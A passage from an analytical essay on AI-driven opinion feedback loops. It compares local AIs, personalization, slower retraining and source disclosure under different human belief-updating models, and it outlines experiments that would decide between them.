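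Keeping more variance isn't necessarily an improvement, because under three of the four rules the local AIs leave people split into two camps, at 0.26 and 0.74. The result also depends on who uses which system. If each AI served a random half of the population, both would output 0.5 and nothing would change. The local systems that Acemoglu and colleagues favour specialize by topic or community, and their advantage is accuracy, which this table doesn't measure.

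**Personalization.** An AI that returns people's own opinions to them preserves all the initial variance here. It preserves less of it once people talk to each other, when even perfect personal predictions reinforce convergence. It is also a poor design for factual questions. If the five opinions are readings of the same quantity, people who start at 0.1 never learn that the best estimate is 0.5.

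Qiu and colleagues object that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, though, the small ones are much harder to lock in. At a mutual trust of 0.11, the factor by which precision returns to people is 0.012 with one user per AI and 1.21 with 100 users. The threshold for lock-in is 1. Even if the AI fully accepted its user's stated confidence, lock-in would require the user to trust the AI's belief more than its stated precision warranted. Users might trust it that much if a personal assistant came to feel like a confidant.

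**Slower retraining.** Retraining speed doesn't affect the table, because a single AI that starts at the average stays there. If the AI starts with an error, slower retraining leaves more of that error in the final consensus under simple averaging. Under anchored averaging, retraining speed doesn't change the final result. The AI eventually reports people's average opinion, and that average lies halfway between their first average of 0.5 and the AI's report, so the average and the report must both end at 0.5.

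For Bayesians who mistake an echo for evidence, slower retraining buys time. If the AI keeps a share ρ of its old pooled belief each round, the precision that people hold eventually grows by a factor *G* per round, where:

*G*² = ρ*G* + (1 − ρ) × 1.21

With full retraining, *G* is 1.10 and precision doubles about every 7 rounds. At ρ = 0.9, *G* is 1.019 and doubling takes about 37 rounds. Retraining speed doesn't change the threshold, since replacing 1.21 with 1 gives *G* = 1 for every ρ below 1. Slower retraining is therefore most attractive when the first answer is good and the facts are stable, which is also when Acemoglu and colleagues recommend it.

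Under an averaging rule, telling users that an AI's answer pools other users' views has no effect unless it changes the weight they give the AI, because averaging rules contain no beliefs about sources. Bayesian users benefit much more, provided they are told exactly what information the answer contains.

A vague note to users may not be enough. In the example with 100 users, lowering their trust in the AI from 0.11 to 0.09 while the AI's trust in them stays at 0.11 reduces the factor to 0.99, just below the threshold. With a million users, their trust would have to fall below about 0.00001. Qiu and colleagues also point out that developers make the same mistake as users when they treat human feedback as independent of the AI that influenced it, and a note to users doesn't correct that.

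Under identity-protective updating, a note about a model's training data can do harm. If it reveals that most of the data came from the other side, people may reject a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted. The effect of disclosure on beliefs therefore depends on whether people use it to judge evidence or to identify opponents.

### Choosing when the models disagree

None of the four proposals helps under every rule, but a company or regulator can still narrow the choice:

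1. Name the outcome that matters and the date by which it matters.
2. Run each option under every rule that the experiments leave plausible, and again with one of the shared assumptions removed.
3. Prefer an option that helps under several rules and harms under none.
4. If no option passes, compare the worst results and how hard each would be to undo.
5. Find the assumption on which the choice turns, and run the cheapest experiment that would settle it.

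If the aim is to keep the variance close to its starting level, one AI for everyone misses that target by 20 to 100 percentage points, depending on the rule, and two local AIs miss it by 21 to 28. The local AIs fail the third step because they do slightly worse under bounded confidence and repulsion, but their worst result is far better. If the aim is instead to avoid two opposed camps, the same table shows that the single AI does better under simple averaging, so the choice can be settled at the first step, before any modelling.

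A company can remove a source note overnight, but it may struggle to rebuild local systems after their users and data have gone. Even if the company can withdraw a change, people's beliefs may not recover. That depends on the updating rule, and only anchored averaging brings beliefs back towards people's first opinions without new influence. Nobody knows which rule applies, so a short trial with a small share of users is safer than a full launch that the company promises to reverse.

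An experiment often needs to test only part of the model to inform a decision. The choice between one AI and two depends on how people respond when an AI's answer is 0.4 away from their own opinion. Simple averaging predicts that they move 0.08 towards the answer, bounded confidence that they don't move, and repulsion that they move 0.08 away. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, one session with 100 people who see the answer and 100 who don't would detect a shift of 0.08 about 80% of the time. The experiment doesn't need to separate simple from anchored averaging, which would take repeated sessions, because local AIs raise the variance under both.

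Disclosure needs a different test. Researchers could show a source note to a random half of participants, repeat the same AI answer several times and then present new evidence. If the note works as intended, people who see it should respond less to the repetitions than those who don't, and at least as much to the new evidence, whichever side the answer favours. Evaluating slower retraining starts with measuring the error in the AI's current answers. On questions of public opinion, a company can measure this error by comparing the answers with a representative survey.
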